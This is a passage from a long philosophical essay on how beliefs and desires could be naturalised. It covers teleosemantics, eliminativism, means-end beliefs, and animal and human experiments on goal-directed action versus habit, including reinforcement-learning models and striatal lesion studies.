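Artiga accepts this result. He argues that describing simple organisms as having representations has explanatory value, and that Burge begs the question by denying this. Schulte and Butlin want to exclude bacteria. Schulte borrows Burge's suggestion that perception begins with constancy mechanisms. He adds these mechanisms, described in non-mental terms, to the requirements for a sensory representation, so a bacterium that merely reacts to the chemicals touching its surface wouldn't qualify. He also uses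 constancy mechanisms in his answer to the distality problem.

Butlin thinks this requirement is too strong. He instead requires an active consumer, in which one process generates behaviour and a separate process fits it to the circumstances. Reaching seems to work like this, since one process could start the arm moving while another steers it towards the handle. In a flower that closes in the cold, the same process does both jobs.

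Either requirement would answer Burge's complaint about flowers, but a reductionist should have a reason for choosing one beyond the fact that it gives the expected list of animals. Butlin's requirement has some appeal because it marks a difference in how behaviour comes about. Burge's claim that representation doesn't *need* reducing is harder to dispute, because perceptual psychology has done well without a reduction. But biologists also explained a great deal with genes before they discovered the chemical nature of genes.

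### Doing without content

Egan regards ascriptions of content as a convenient gloss. She thinks cognitive science would still describe more than wiring without them, because its theories also specify which mathematical function a mechanism computes. David Marr's theory of vision, for example, describes an early stage of seeing as applying a certain filter to the light intensities in the retinal image. In a world where the mechanism's output had nothing to do with the edges of objects, it would still compute the same function, and only the gloss would change.

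A reductionist can ask what makes it true that the mechanism computes that function. Any mechanism handles a limited range of inputs and sometimes breaks down, so its behaviour fits many functions, as Maya's sums fit both plus and quus. If what the mechanism was selected to do determines which function it computes, then Egan's theory already includes the facts that teleosemantics relies on. Egan could appeal instead to how the mechanism is built, but she would still have to say which behaviour counts as a breakdown.

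Paul and Patricia Churchland are more radical. In 1981 Paul Churchland argued that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory, and a poor one. He said that it has hardly advanced since the ancient Greeks, explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or learning, and doesn't fit well with neuroscience. He expected it to be discarded like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. If he is right, there are no beliefs or desires to reduce.

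But a theory that doesn't explain sleep can still be right about why Maya opened the fridge, and Papineau's evidence about chocolate supports exactly this core of the theory. The Churchlands also don't abandon representation. Paul Churchland's later work treats patterns of activity across many neurons as something like maps, so he still has to explain what makes them maps of one thing and not another.

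A milder position, between theirs and realism, is that beliefs and desires don't, strictly speaking, exist, although we can't in practice stop talking about them. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, report that Dennett sketched this view in 1987 as an emerging consensus. It is hard to reconcile with *True Believers*, where Dennett calls belief a perfectly objective phenomenon.

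Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that simple minds lack content but that people who use language have it. They grant that a frog's internal state reliably correlates with flies, and that evolution has directed the frog at flies. But a correlation can't be true or false, and they argue that selection, which favors whatever works, doesn't add truth conditions to it. On their view, only shared practices such as language provide standards of truth.

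Teleosemanticists will say that they have already met this demand, since a state that needs food to perform its function is in error when there is none. Hutto and Myin can call this failure rather than falsehood, and for frogs the choice of word may not matter much. But they too hold that Maya's beliefs have content, so they still have to explain how shared practices gave words their content when the people who began those practices had no contentful thoughts.

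### Democracy and quarks

The Stanford Encyclopedia says that no naturalistic theory yet makes clear how people think about democracy, virtue, quarks and carburettors. Peacocke and others have argued that teleosemantics has a special difficulty here. It may work for thoughts about food and mates, which affected who survived, but democracy is far too recent to have shaped the human brain in this way. Quarks are in everything, so they were present whether or not a brain state helped someone, and no simple account of selection could pick them out as what the state represents.

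Millikan answers that evolution didn't have to select each concept, because a new concept can derive a function from the mechanism that produced it. A chameleon's new shade of brown, for example, derives its function from the mechanism that changes the animal's colour. The surroundings make that function specific, since the shade has to hide the chameleon on the particular branch it is on.

Millikan extends the idea to learning. Suppose people have inherited a mechanism for recognising individuals by their faces. When Maya first met her flatmate, the mechanism acquired the purpose of recognising that particular person, whom none of Maya's ancestors ever saw. Millikan also holds that a concept's reference depends on what the concept has the function of recognising, not on what the thinker believes about the thing recognised. Two physicists with different theories of quarks could therefore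 be thinking about the same particles.

This works well for the flatmate, who was standing in front of Maya when Maya learned to recognise her. It is less clear how it works for quarks. We can say, without mentioning content, that the chameleon's colour has to match the branch. A physicist's concept of a quark would have to track whatever causes certain experimental results. But the detectors and the protons that quarks make up also cause those results, so the distality problem comes back in a harder form. Perhaps the physicist's other concepts, such as charge and mass, can exclude the wrong candidates, provided that those concepts already have content.

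The concept of democracy raises a further difficulty, because people's beliefs about democracy seem to be part of what settles which countries the word covers. Two people may disagree, for example, about whether a country that holds elections but jails its journalists is a democracy. When two physicists disagree about quarks, by contrast, there is a kind of particle that could make one right and the other wrong whatever either of them believes. A reductionist might build the concept of democracy out of simpler ones, such as choosing, ruling and counting votes, but those would need explaining too, and people also disagree about how to combine them.

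Interpretationists seem to have an easier time, because they can ascribe any belief that makes sense of what someone says and does. Dennett says that without language nobody could want anything as specific as a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Beliefs about democracy presumably depend on language even more. But an interpreter who relies on what Maya says about democracy has to know what her words mean, and Davidson thinks we can only work out her meanings and beliefs together. A reductionist who appeals to language has to explain how the word "democracy" came to have its meaning among the people Maya learned it from.

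## Whether a belief must join with a desire through content about means and ends

Interpretationists and teleosemanticists disagree about what gives Maya's belief its content, but both say that it explains her trip to the kitchen only because she also wants to eat. It is easy to confuse this modest claim with two stronger ones. The three claims are:

- A belief leads to action only together with a desire.
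- Whenever a belief and a desire lead to action, some state of the person represents that the action will bring about the outcome.
- A belief has content only because it can combine with desires in this way.

Suppose Maya wants curry, believes there is curry in the fridge, and walks to the kitchen. Neither her desire nor her belief is about walking. Over years of meals, her brain might have formed a link that makes her walk to the kitchen when she wants a food and believes it is in the fridge. Her walking would then depend on both a belief and a desire, but nothing in her would have to represent that walking to the kitchen gets her curry.

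Even if nobody ever acts without a means-end belief, a belief that a given action will bring about a given outcome, it doesn't follow that beliefs get their content from their role in action. Fodor could agree that Maya needs such a belief to act and still hold that her symbol for curry is about curry because of what causes it. On his theory, her belief that Lima is the capital of Peru would have its content even if it could never affect anything she did.

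### The case for means-end beliefs

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, argues that we can't tell from an animal's behaviour what it wants without knowing what it thinks, or what it thinks without knowing what it wants. If an animal screams when an eagle appears, its behaviour fits even the absurd explanation that it wants to eat the eagle and thinks the scream will make the eagle drop dead. Bennett rules this out by looking beyond the single episode. An animal's beliefs depend on what its senses can detect, and its basic wants stay fairly constant unless its condition changes, as when it eats its fill. The wants we ascribe to it now must therefore fit what it does later.

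Bennett gives means-end beliefs a special place in such explanations. Saying that an animal calls because it thinks there is a predator nearby doesn't explain why that thought makes it call. The full explanation is that the animal wants its companions to be safe and, because it thinks there is a predator nearby, thinks that calling will make them safe. Only the belief about calling connects directly with both the want and the behaviour, so we have to ascribe the belief about the predator through the belief about calling.

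This is a good reason to look for means-end beliefs when interpreting animals, but it concerns our evidence for beliefs. A doctor may detect an infection only by the fever it causes, but causing a fever isn't what makes it an infection. To conclude that beliefs get their content from their role in action, we would need another premise, such as the interpretationist's view that having a belief consists in being open to a certain kind of interpretation.

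Another argument is that if only wiring links Maya's belief and desire to her walking, their contents don't favour walking over singing. Someone with different wiring could have the same belief and desire and burst into song, and the contents would fit the singing just as well. The belief that going to the kitchen will get her curry does favour walking, because it is about both the action and the outcome. Given that belief, walking makes sense as a way of getting what she wants.

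### Information built into a disposition

Papineau thinks that wiring can itself represent the connection between an action and its outcome. Papineau, in *Human Minds*, starts from drives, such as hunger, whose purpose is to make an animal do things that lead to a particular outcome. Suppose a hungry fish does B in circumstances C because its ancestors got food, O, that way. Papineau says that the fish's drive represents O, and that its disposition to do B represents the causal fact that

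B in C will produce O.

The disposition serves its biological purpose only if this is true. It must also have a physical basis, because a fish with the disposition differs physically from one without it. Together with hunger and a perception of C, this basis produces B, much as a premise about means would in practical reasoning. Some philosophers would say the fish only knows *how* to get food, but Papineau is reluctant to put much weight on that distinction.

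If he is right, the wiring that takes Maya to the fridge also represents that going there gets her food. But then even fish have states with means-end content, so requiring such content excludes very little. A stricter requirement is that the information be in a form that can combine with other information.

Papineau describes a primate that shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws apples at predators when it is threatened. It has, in his sense, the information that shaking trees produces apples and the information that throwing apples repels predators. But if a predator appears when the primate has no apples, it won't shake a tree, because only hunger triggers shaking. A person who held both pieces of information as explicit beliefs could combine them and shake the tree.

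Papineau (2001) proposed in *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition* that something like this separates people from other animals. He suggested that animals use a means to an end only if they or their ancestors have used it for that end before, whereas people can learn a new means by watching. In *Human Minds* he tests several versions of this idea and finds counterexamples to all of them. Ordinary conditioning can lead an animal to use a new means. If apples have regularly come before meals, a primate may come to want apples for their own sake. If predators then trigger this want too, the primate will shake an apple tree when threatened, even though neither it nor its ancestors ever did so before. Other animals can also learn by observation. Japanese quail that watched another quail peck or step on a treadle copied it only if they also saw it get food.

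Even so, Papineau thinks it matters a great deal whether information about means is explicit. In *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition* (2004), he points out that if a rat's knowledge that pressing a lever brings food is just its disposition to press when hungry, the rat can use that knowledge only by pressing. Maya's explicit belief that going to the fridge will get a person curry can lead her to go there, send a friend there, or hide the curry from her flatmate. But the difference may be one of degree. In *Rational or associative?*, Papineau and Heyes argue that the usual contrast between associative and rational explanations of animal behaviour is unclear and distracts researchers from asking which abilities each animal has.

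### States that describe and direct at once

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, proposes that some simple representations direct action and describe the world at once. In an example she borrows from Elizabeth Anscombe, a grocery list can do either job, telling someone what to buy or recording what they have bought. A hen's food call does both. Its function is to bring her chicks to eat, so it directs them to come. Coming gets them fed only if there is food where she is, so the call also describes that place as having food. A bee's dance likewise directs other bees to a place and describes it as having nectar. Millikan assumes that the call makes a chick come without the chick forming a belief about food, combining it with a desire to eat and then working out what to do.

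If this is right, a state can have content without being joined with a desire, and without anything that represents a means to an end. So the requirement can't apply to every representation, but it might still apply to beliefs. Millikan holds that a purely descriptive state is useful only in combination with a goal, and a goal only in combination with information about the facts. An animal that has either kind of state must therefore already be capable of simple practical inference. A chick might also come to the call only when it is hungry. In that case the call does join with a desire, and Papineau could say that the chick's disposition represents that coming when called brings food.

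Millikan suspects that human intentions also describe and direct. If Maya intends to go to the kitchen, her intention guides her there, and she can also use it as information about where she will be, for instance when deciding whether to offer her flatmate a cup of tea. A separate belief that she will be in the kitchen would only duplicate information her brain already contains.

In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga objects that this proposal, combined with the core of teleosemantics, implies that *every* representation both describes and directs. One possible reason is that, on Millikan's theory, Maya's belief has a truth condition because it guides systems that do something for her, and a state that guides a system seems at least partly directive. There would then be no purely descriptive beliefs to contrast with the hen's call.

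Papineau's point that beliefs have no characteristic effects of their own may preserve the contrast, since he also uses it to identify belief-like states in animals. Seeing a fruit tree, for example, might lead an animal to sit in its shade when hot and climb it when hungry. This needs careful testing, because the animal may be responding to the shadow in one case and the fruit in the other. Frogs use different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and escape threats, so their visual states may not be belief-like even though their behaviour varies.

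Some habits may lead us to act without means-end content, but they don't show that a belief and a desire can do so, because these habits don't need a desire to set them off. Papineau describes a kind of learning that connects a stimulus with a response but not with an outcome, so that an animal presses a lever whenever a bell rings, hungry or not. Maya may open the fridge in this way whenever she passes it.

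Skills are a better example. Suppose the fridge door sticks, and Maya has learned to lift the handle slightly as she pulls. She lifts it when she wants the door open, but if asked, she might deny doing so. It seems wrong to say she believes that lifting will open the door. Papineau could still say that her skill represents that lifting will open it, just as the fish's disposition has representational content. So skills are evidence against requiring an explicit belief for every movement, but not against his weaker requirement.

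### What puts a means-end belief to use?

Suppose that Maya does explicitly believe that going to the fridge will get her curry. How do this belief and her desire for curry make her go? Perhaps she also believes that if she wants something, and an action will get it, then she should do that action. But this belief would have to join with her first belief and her desire, and if that takes yet another belief, she would need infinitely many beliefs. Lewis Carroll described a similar regress in an 1895 dialogue, in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion without a further premise that the conclusion follows. Once that premise is added, the tortoise asks for another, and so on.

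To stop the regress, we have to allow that some states cause Maya to act without a further belief connecting them to the action. Every theory therefore needs some such wiring, so we can't object to a theory just because it includes some.

But the regress doesn't show that means-end beliefs are unnecessary. Someone who thinks we need them can propose a single general link, by which a desire for any outcome and a belief that some action will bring it about together cause that action. The same link would take Maya to the fridge for curry and to the bus stop for a bus. It would also make her actions depend on the contents of her beliefs in a way that the special wiring for fridges does not, since she would sing if she came to believe that singing would get her curry.

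*Practical reasoning in a modular mind* describes a very simple system of this sort. It takes the strongest current desire, for P, and searches for a belief of the form "if Q, then P", either in memory or by prompting other systems to form one. It then checks whether there is already a motor programme for Q. If Maya's brain already had a programme for walking, the search could stop at walking to the fridge, and she would need no belief about how to move her legs.

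A belief about means and ends has to represent that the action would *bring about* the outcome. The "if" of elementary logic is too weak for this, because "if Q, then P" is true there whenever Q is false. "If Maya stands on her head, she will get curry" would be true simply because she isn't going to stand on her head. A correlation isn't enough either. The light in the fridge comes on shortly before Maya gets her curry, but switching on a light would not feed her.

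This causal content would be hard to explain if states represented whatever they correlate with. Success semantics can explain it more easily, because acting on the belief gets Maya her curry only if going to the fridge causes her to get it.

### Acting for a reason

The fish in Papineau's *Human Minds* has means-end information without knowing that it has a reason to do anything. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that people sometimes act in a similar way and sometimes quite differently. In one example, Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. She likes lilies and also appreciates being given flowers. Either fact could justify what he does, so we need to know what makes one of them his reason.

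Teleologists, as Butterfill calls philosophers such as Millikan, explain a person's reason by the function of the action. On their view, Sarah's liking lilies is Ashwin's reason if that is the condition under which his action normally succeeds in cheering someone up. Mentalists, such as Davidson, say that his reason depends on what is in his mind. Butterfill thinks each view is right about some actions. People who see the last bus about to leave may run without considering whether they hope to reach it in time or to make the driver wait. Butterfill calls this information-based but unreflective action. In other cases, people act partly *because* they are aware of something as a reason, and only Mentalists can explain those cases.

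This matters for reductionists who claim that beliefs get their content from their role in action. They have to say which actions a belief should lead to without relying on what the belief is about. A Teleologist can do this, but a Mentalist's account would be circular, because on the Mentalist's view the content of a person's beliefs determines what the person is doing and why. The reduction could not begin unless some actions were unreflective.

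Butterfill argues against explaining every action by its function, using the example of Tom, a driver who overtakes recklessly to impress Ayesha although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Tom's action has a purpose but is irrational, and Butterfill thinks the Teleologist can't say both. The Teleologist might be able to say both by using Papineau's distinction. Suppose Tom's friends used to admire this sort of driving. He might then have a disposition that carries the information that overtaking impresses people, along with an explicit belief that it won't impress Ayesha. The disposition would explain the purpose of his overtaking, and the belief would explain why it was irrational. This weakens Butterfill's example, though it doesn't explain what it is to be aware of a reason.

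Being aware of a reason also takes more than a means-end belief. In another example, Ayesha kisses Tom to console him without knowing why a kiss should console him. Bennett similarly says that most people have based their beliefs about means on experience, without understanding why the means worked. An animal could therefore have means-end beliefs without being able to reflect on its reasons.

Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, goes further by arguing that animals can have reasons for action without having conceptual abilities, which would let them take a piece of information apart and recombine its elements in any context. On Hurley's view, what an animal perceives explains what it does only in the context of its intentions, and the animal must be able to separate means from ends, for example by using several means to one end or one means to several ends. But it may be able to do this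 only in certain areas of its life, which Hurley calls islands of practical rationality. Papineau's primate might know half a dozen ways of getting apples when it is hungry and be unable to use any of them when it is in danger. If Hurley is right, an animal can meet the requirement for means-end information in one area of its life and fail to meet it in another.

### Why have beliefs and desires at all?

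Kim Sterelny and Peter Godfrey-Smith have argued that beliefs and desires evolved because they make behaviour more flexible than reflexes can. *The adaptive importance of cognitive efficiency* (2010) replies that an animal driven by reflexes can be just as flexible, and that beliefs and desires evolved because they make it easier to produce the same behaviour. Schulz, in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, illustrates this with an ape deciding whether to join a coalition. Suppose there are 6 coalitions worth joining, and 4 gestures by which each might invite the ape. An ape that relied on reflexes would need 24 links to joining, one from each combination of coalition and gesture. An ape that could represent *good coalition* and *invitation* would need only 11 links: 6 to the first representation, 4 to the second and 1 from the pair to joining. If the other apes adopted a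 new gesture, the ape with representations would need 1 more link, while the ape with reflexes would need 6.

This ape doesn't yet need a desire. Schulz says representing the world shortens an animal's table of responses, whereas representing goals lets the animal compute what to do without the table. States that describe the world might therefore have evolved because they were efficient, before there were any desires for them to combine with. Papineau wouldn't count the ape's representations as belief-like if they only ever led to joining. Whether beliefs can lead to action without desires may depend partly on what we call a belief.

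Schulz allows that some decisions are hard to make by reflex. If A causes both B and C, an animal that represents this can bring about B by acting on A, without first wasting effort on C. He thinks a sophisticated reflexive animal could mimic this by learning quickly which intervention works, but it would still have to try different ones. Explicit means-end information seems most valuable when trying interventions takes a lot of effort or is risky.

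His theory does not by itself explain where content comes from. *Efficient cognition*, a review of his book, says that the representations in his theory are physical inner states that cognitive science posits and that already have semantic properties.

### What the brain would have to contain

If beliefs and desires only have to act together, a reduction needs one set of states that varies with the animal's circumstances, another that varies with what it is after, and a pathway on which the two combine. In Maya, the first would represent that there is curry in the fridge, and the second that she eats curry. No state would have to represent how walking leads to eating. The theory needs even less for Millikan's hen and chicks, because a single pathway leads from the hen finding food, through her call, to the chicks coming.

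On Papineau's account of dispositions, the neural pathway itself carries content. A neuroscientist might search Maya's brain for a pattern of firing that meant "going to the fridge gets me food" and find none, because the information lay in the strength of the connections between other states. Those connections would get their content from the past successes that built them.

Explicit means-end beliefs need more machinery. The animal would need separate states for actions and outcomes, a way to represent that an action brings about an outcome, and a mechanism that uses this information to pursue whatever the animal currently wants. If the animal stopped wanting the outcome, it should then stop the action without learning a new response. This is close to one of the tests that Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed for animals.

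If beliefs have content only because they can combine with desires, the content of every belief depends on pathways that lead from it towards action. If those pathways had to be working now, an injury that cut them would leave Maya with no beliefs, though she might still watch her flatmate eat the curry and seem to know what was happening. A theory based on selected functions avoids this result, since a damaged system can keep its function, but it has to make content depend on history.

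The claim works best for means-end beliefs. If a belief makes Maya do B when she wants O, and it is true when doing B will get her O, then its content is that B will bring about O. Her belief that Lima is the capital of Peru is much further from action. It might help her win a quiz, but she will win by saying "Lima" if that is the answer on the quizmaster's card, even if the card is wrong. To show that her belief is about the capital of Peru and not about quiz cards, a defender of the theory has to find other things she might do because of it, such as going to Lima to visit the Peruvian parliament, and there may be nothing of that kind she would ever want to do.

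## What experiments on animals show about goal-directed action

A hungry rat pressing a lever for food is a much simpler case than Maya's belief about Lima, and psychologists can change both what the rat wants and what pressing the lever achieves. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) restate their 1990 proposal that an animal's action warrants explanation by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it depends on a rational interaction between a desire and an instrumental belief (their term for a means-end belief). The rat would have to want the food and believe that pressing the lever causes access to it.

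The desire and the belief can be tested separately. If the rat presses because it wants the food, it should press less once it stops wanting it. If it presses because it believes that pressing brings food, it should press less once pressing no longer affects whether food comes. *Hierarchical Action Control* calls actions "goal-directed" if they are sensitive to both changes. Psychologists usually contrast these with habits, which a stimulus triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

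### Spoiling the food

The first test is outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that didn't depend on pressing. They then made half the rats averse to the food they had worked for and the other half averse to the free food. In experiments of this sort, the aversion comes from lithium chloride, which makes a rat ill after it has eaten. Finally, they gave the rats an extinction test, in which the lever was available but no food was delivered. The rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

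All the rats had been ill, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so feeling unwell can't explain the difference in pressing. No food arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't learn then that pressing now produced something nasty. If training had only connected the sight of the lever with pressing, the two groups should have pressed equally, so something in the rats must have recorded which food the lever produced.

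Later work complicated this result. Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press for sugar solution in a single session and then made them ill once. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (2005), Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson report that in several such experiments the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again between the illness and the test. The illness had made the sugar disgusting, but the rats had to discover this by drinking it. Balleine and Dickinson call this discovery incentive learning.

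Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats gave up an action after one pairing of its outcome with illness, without tasting the outcome again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the action's position in a sequence mattered. In one session, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and rewarded the sequence with sugar solution. Eight rats received an injection that made them ill immediately after the session. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. When tested without sugar the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the other group, but the first action just as much. In another experiment, every rat was injected immediately, and half then tasted the sugar again before the test. Tasting it reduced the first action but had no effect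 on the second.

Balleine and colleagues favour the explanation that a Pavlovian process, in which signals of food affect behaviour directly, influences actions close to the food, while earlier actions depend on how good the animal has found the food to be. If so, a drop in responding after devaluation isn't enough to show that a means-end belief has combined with a desire, and the earlier action gives better evidence of this.

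### Breaking the link between action and food

To test for the belief, experimenters leave the food alone and change what pressing does. Suppose that a press has a 5 per cent chance of producing a pellet, and that no pellets come otherwise. The experimenter then starts giving free pellets, so that any second without a press has a 5 per cent chance of a pellet too. A simple measure of what pressing achieves is

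ΔP = P(food, given a press) − P(food, given no press),

which falls from 0.05 to 0. Pressing still produces a pellet as often as it did. A rat that had only learned that pellets follow presses would have no reason to stop, but rats do press less. Free pellets might also fill the rat up, so careful versions use two levers that earn different foods and give only one of the foods free. If the rat cuts back mainly on the lever for that food, fullness isn't the whole explanation.

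An omission schedule goes further and makes the action counterproductive. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway with a food bowl that moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far. A chick one metre from the bowl that ran half a metre towards it ended up a metre and a half away, while a chick that backed off one metre would have reached the bowl. The chicks kept running towards the bowl. Heyes and Dickinson concluded that a chick's approach to food is not based on a belief that approaching will get it there.

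The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff disagreed, arguing that the chicks reached the food about 30 per cent of the time and that this was perhaps enough to sustain a belief that approaching was useful. Heyes and Dickinson replied with data from a pigeon that had learned that a small light signalled food. It pecked at the light, as pigeons do, but each peck now cancelled the food. The pecking died away, the food returned and the pecking started again, a cycle that occurred twice in 40 trials. The pecking resumed because food came when the bird did not peck. On a belief-based explanation, those trials should have taught it to leave the light alone.

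This seems a good answer for pecking. But the pigeon could still have beliefs, and could even notice what its pecking does, just as people scratch insect bites knowing that scratching will make them worse.

One of Allen and Bekoff's two broader objections was that no experiment tests a hypothesis about belief on its own, because we can always save the hypothesis by changing a background assumption. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and give an example. An experimenter might make hungry rats thirsty instead, expecting them to want sugar solution more, and conclude that their pressing isn't intentional if they press no more than before. But a shift from hunger to thirst changes how much rats work for sugar solution only if they have previously drunk it while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson still defend their tests as useful in practice. They say that unless we agree on when to give up explanations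 by belief, we will end up using such explanations even for sunflowers turning to the light.

The other objection was that content might affect behaviour without practical reasoning. A predator's "search image" of its prey could guide where it looks without combining with a means-end belief. Heyes and Dickinson ask how we would know that such a state had content for the predator, since natural selection makes even mindless behaviour look sensible in ordinary surroundings.

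The demand for evidence is fair, but lever-pressing need not be its only source. In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen look for states that can combine with other information and with a variety of motives, and they allow that a state can be more or less belief-like. A piping plover fails this test in one respect. It can learn which people threaten its nest, but its only response to a threat there is to feign a broken wing and lead the intruder away. In *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial*, Allen doubts that we should settle on a criterion before doing the experiments. Chemists worked out what gold is by comparing samples, and a strict early definition by colour and hardness would have hindered them.

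### Stored values and predicted outcomes

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, gives a more exact account of how habits differ from goal-directed actions. As Haas (2023) explains in *The Evaluative Mind*, it distinguishes a state's reward, which is what the state is worth in itself, from its value, which is how much reward one can expect to follow from it. Drinking coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans isn't, but it has value because it leads to coffee.

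One way to learn values is by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction by comparing it with what comes next:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)
V(s) ← V(s) + αδ.

Here V(s) is the stored value of the current situation, r is the reward received on leaving it, and V(s′) is the stored value of the next situation. The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards, and α sets how fast values change. The prediction error, δ, is positive when things turn out better than expected. If Maya's kitchen has a high stored value and the hall outside it has none yet, walking from the hall into the kitchen produces a positive error, and the hall gains value even though nobody eats there.

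Actions can be assigned values in the same way. Suppose half of a rat's presses produce a pellet worth 20, and nothing else follows, so δ is the reward minus the stored value. If the stored value is 8 and a pellet arrives, δ is 12, and with α at 0.1 the value rises to 9.2. If the next press produces nothing, the value falls to 8.28. Over many presses it settles near 10.

Now the experimenter spoils the pellets while the rat is away from the lever. A model-free chooser, which relies on stored values of actions, still has 10 for pressing, because it hasn't pressed since the food changed. It presses. A model-based chooser works out the value when it has to choose:

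before: 0.5 × 20 = 10
after: 0.5 × 0 = 0.

It therefore has no reason to press. Both would eventually stop in an extinction test, but the model-free chooser would need many unrewarded presses to lower its stored value of 10.

The model-based chooser has to store something like a means-end belief (pressing brings a pellet half the time) and something like a desire (pellets are worth 20), and either can change while the other stays the same. The model-free chooser stores only a single number, which contains no information about pellets and could equally have come from sugar or water.

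On this model, a rat in the re-tasting experiments may still use the old value of 20 in its calculation if it is ill but hasn't tasted the sugar again. If so, it will press as much as a model-free rat, even though its pressing is goal-directed.

### Separating the two in the brain

If one brain system stores the link between action and outcome and another produces habits, damage should be able to disable one and spare the other. Much of the evidence comes from the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps to select actions. In *The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning*, rats learned to press two levers for different foods. Damage to the rear of the dorsomedial striatum, the part nearer the midline, made them insensitive both to devaluation and to a broken link between lever and food. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum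 preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, trained rats under conditions that normally produce habits. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, which lies further to the side, remained sensitive to devaluation.

The prefrontal cortex shows a similar contrast. Killcross and Coutureau (2003), in *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats*, damaged one of two neighbouring regions, the prelimbic or the infralimbic. Healthy rats responded to a change in the food's value after a little training but not after a lot. Rats with prelimbic damage did not respond to the change after either amount of training, while rats with infralimbic damage responded after both.

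Another separation, between sensitivity to a goal's value and sensitivity to an action's effects, bears more directly on beliefs and desires. The 2013 review *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* reports that rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, in the lower striatum, fail the devaluation test but still notice when an action stops making a difference. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex show the reverse. *A role for medial prefrontal dopaminergic innervation in instrumental conditioning* (2009) describes rats that couldn't adapt to a changed link between action and food after a drug blocked dopamine in the prelimbic cortex, though they could still represent the goal. These results are what we would expect if goal-directed action combined a desire-like state with a belief-like one.

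Researchers have not settled which brain regions goal-directed action depends on, however. The 2013 review lists prelimbic damage among the injuries that abolish sensitivity both to an outcome's value and to the link between action and outcome. But Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, found that rats with medial prefrontal damage could adjust when that link changed. In primates, according to the review, the orbitofrontal cortex also matters for sensitivity to devaluation. Moreover, a lesion can show that a region is needed for a performance, but not that the region holds the content of a belief or desire.

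### Does the division hold?

Recent work on rodents mostly supports the distinction between goal-directed actions and habits. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After the initial training, some mice spent two days on the final schedule, while an overtrained group spent seven. Each mouse was tested once after drinking its fill of the flavour it had worked for and once after drinking its fill of the other flavour. The briefly trained mice pressed much less after drinking the flavour they had worked for, but the overtrained mice pressed equally in both tests. When each press postponed the next drink, the overtrained mice also pressed more than the briefly trained mice and so earned fewer drinks. Inhibiting the dorsolateral striatum made overtrained mice sensitive again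 to both the drink's reduced value and the effect of pressing.

How often food is available, as well as the amount of training, can affect whether rats remain sensitive to devaluation. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats trained extensively on two levers stayed sensitive when food became available on average every 90 seconds, but not every 15 seconds.

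The expected change is hard to find in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that after three days of practice, but not after one, people kept pressing keys for a snack they had just eaten too much of. Three later studies failed to replicate this. In two of them, most participants ignored the devaluation even after a single day, which the researchers took as a sign that habits form very quickly. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected instead that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They used money in place of food, and devalued an outcome by making it cost the participant money. Three days of training again made no difference among their 107 participants, but most now behaved in a goal-directed way. Those who didn't tended to be people who had misunderstood the devaluation or for whom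 it had worked less well.

Heyes and Dickinson had warned about this error in the case of thirsty rats, and it is serious for anyone who infers habits from a failure to respond. The three experiments in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* changed the link between action and reward, and they didn't reveal human habits either. People surely have habits and may be able to override them when they have time to think, but *Does time pressure reveal habits?* reports that two tests designed to take that time away gave different results.

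It is also unclear what a habit is. Many researchers equate habits with model-free control, but *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* argues that no coherent theory explains how the two systems work and interact, and that some writers take the model-free system to store links between stimuli and responses, not values. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found evidence for such links in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. Mice chose a left or right port according to the pitch of a sound. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine release followed the mouse's movements and shrank as the sound came to predict the movement. It rose again when white noise replaced the familiar sound, and it did not depend on the size of the reward. Artificially stimulating this release made the mice more likely to repeat what they had just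 done in response to that sound. So a habit can form partly because the animal repeats an action, without a stored value for that action.

The broad division between actions that depend on their outcomes and actions that don't therefore looks well founded in rodents. It is less clear whether there are exactly two systems, or whether everything outside the goal-directed one works the same way.

### What makes a neural state a desire?

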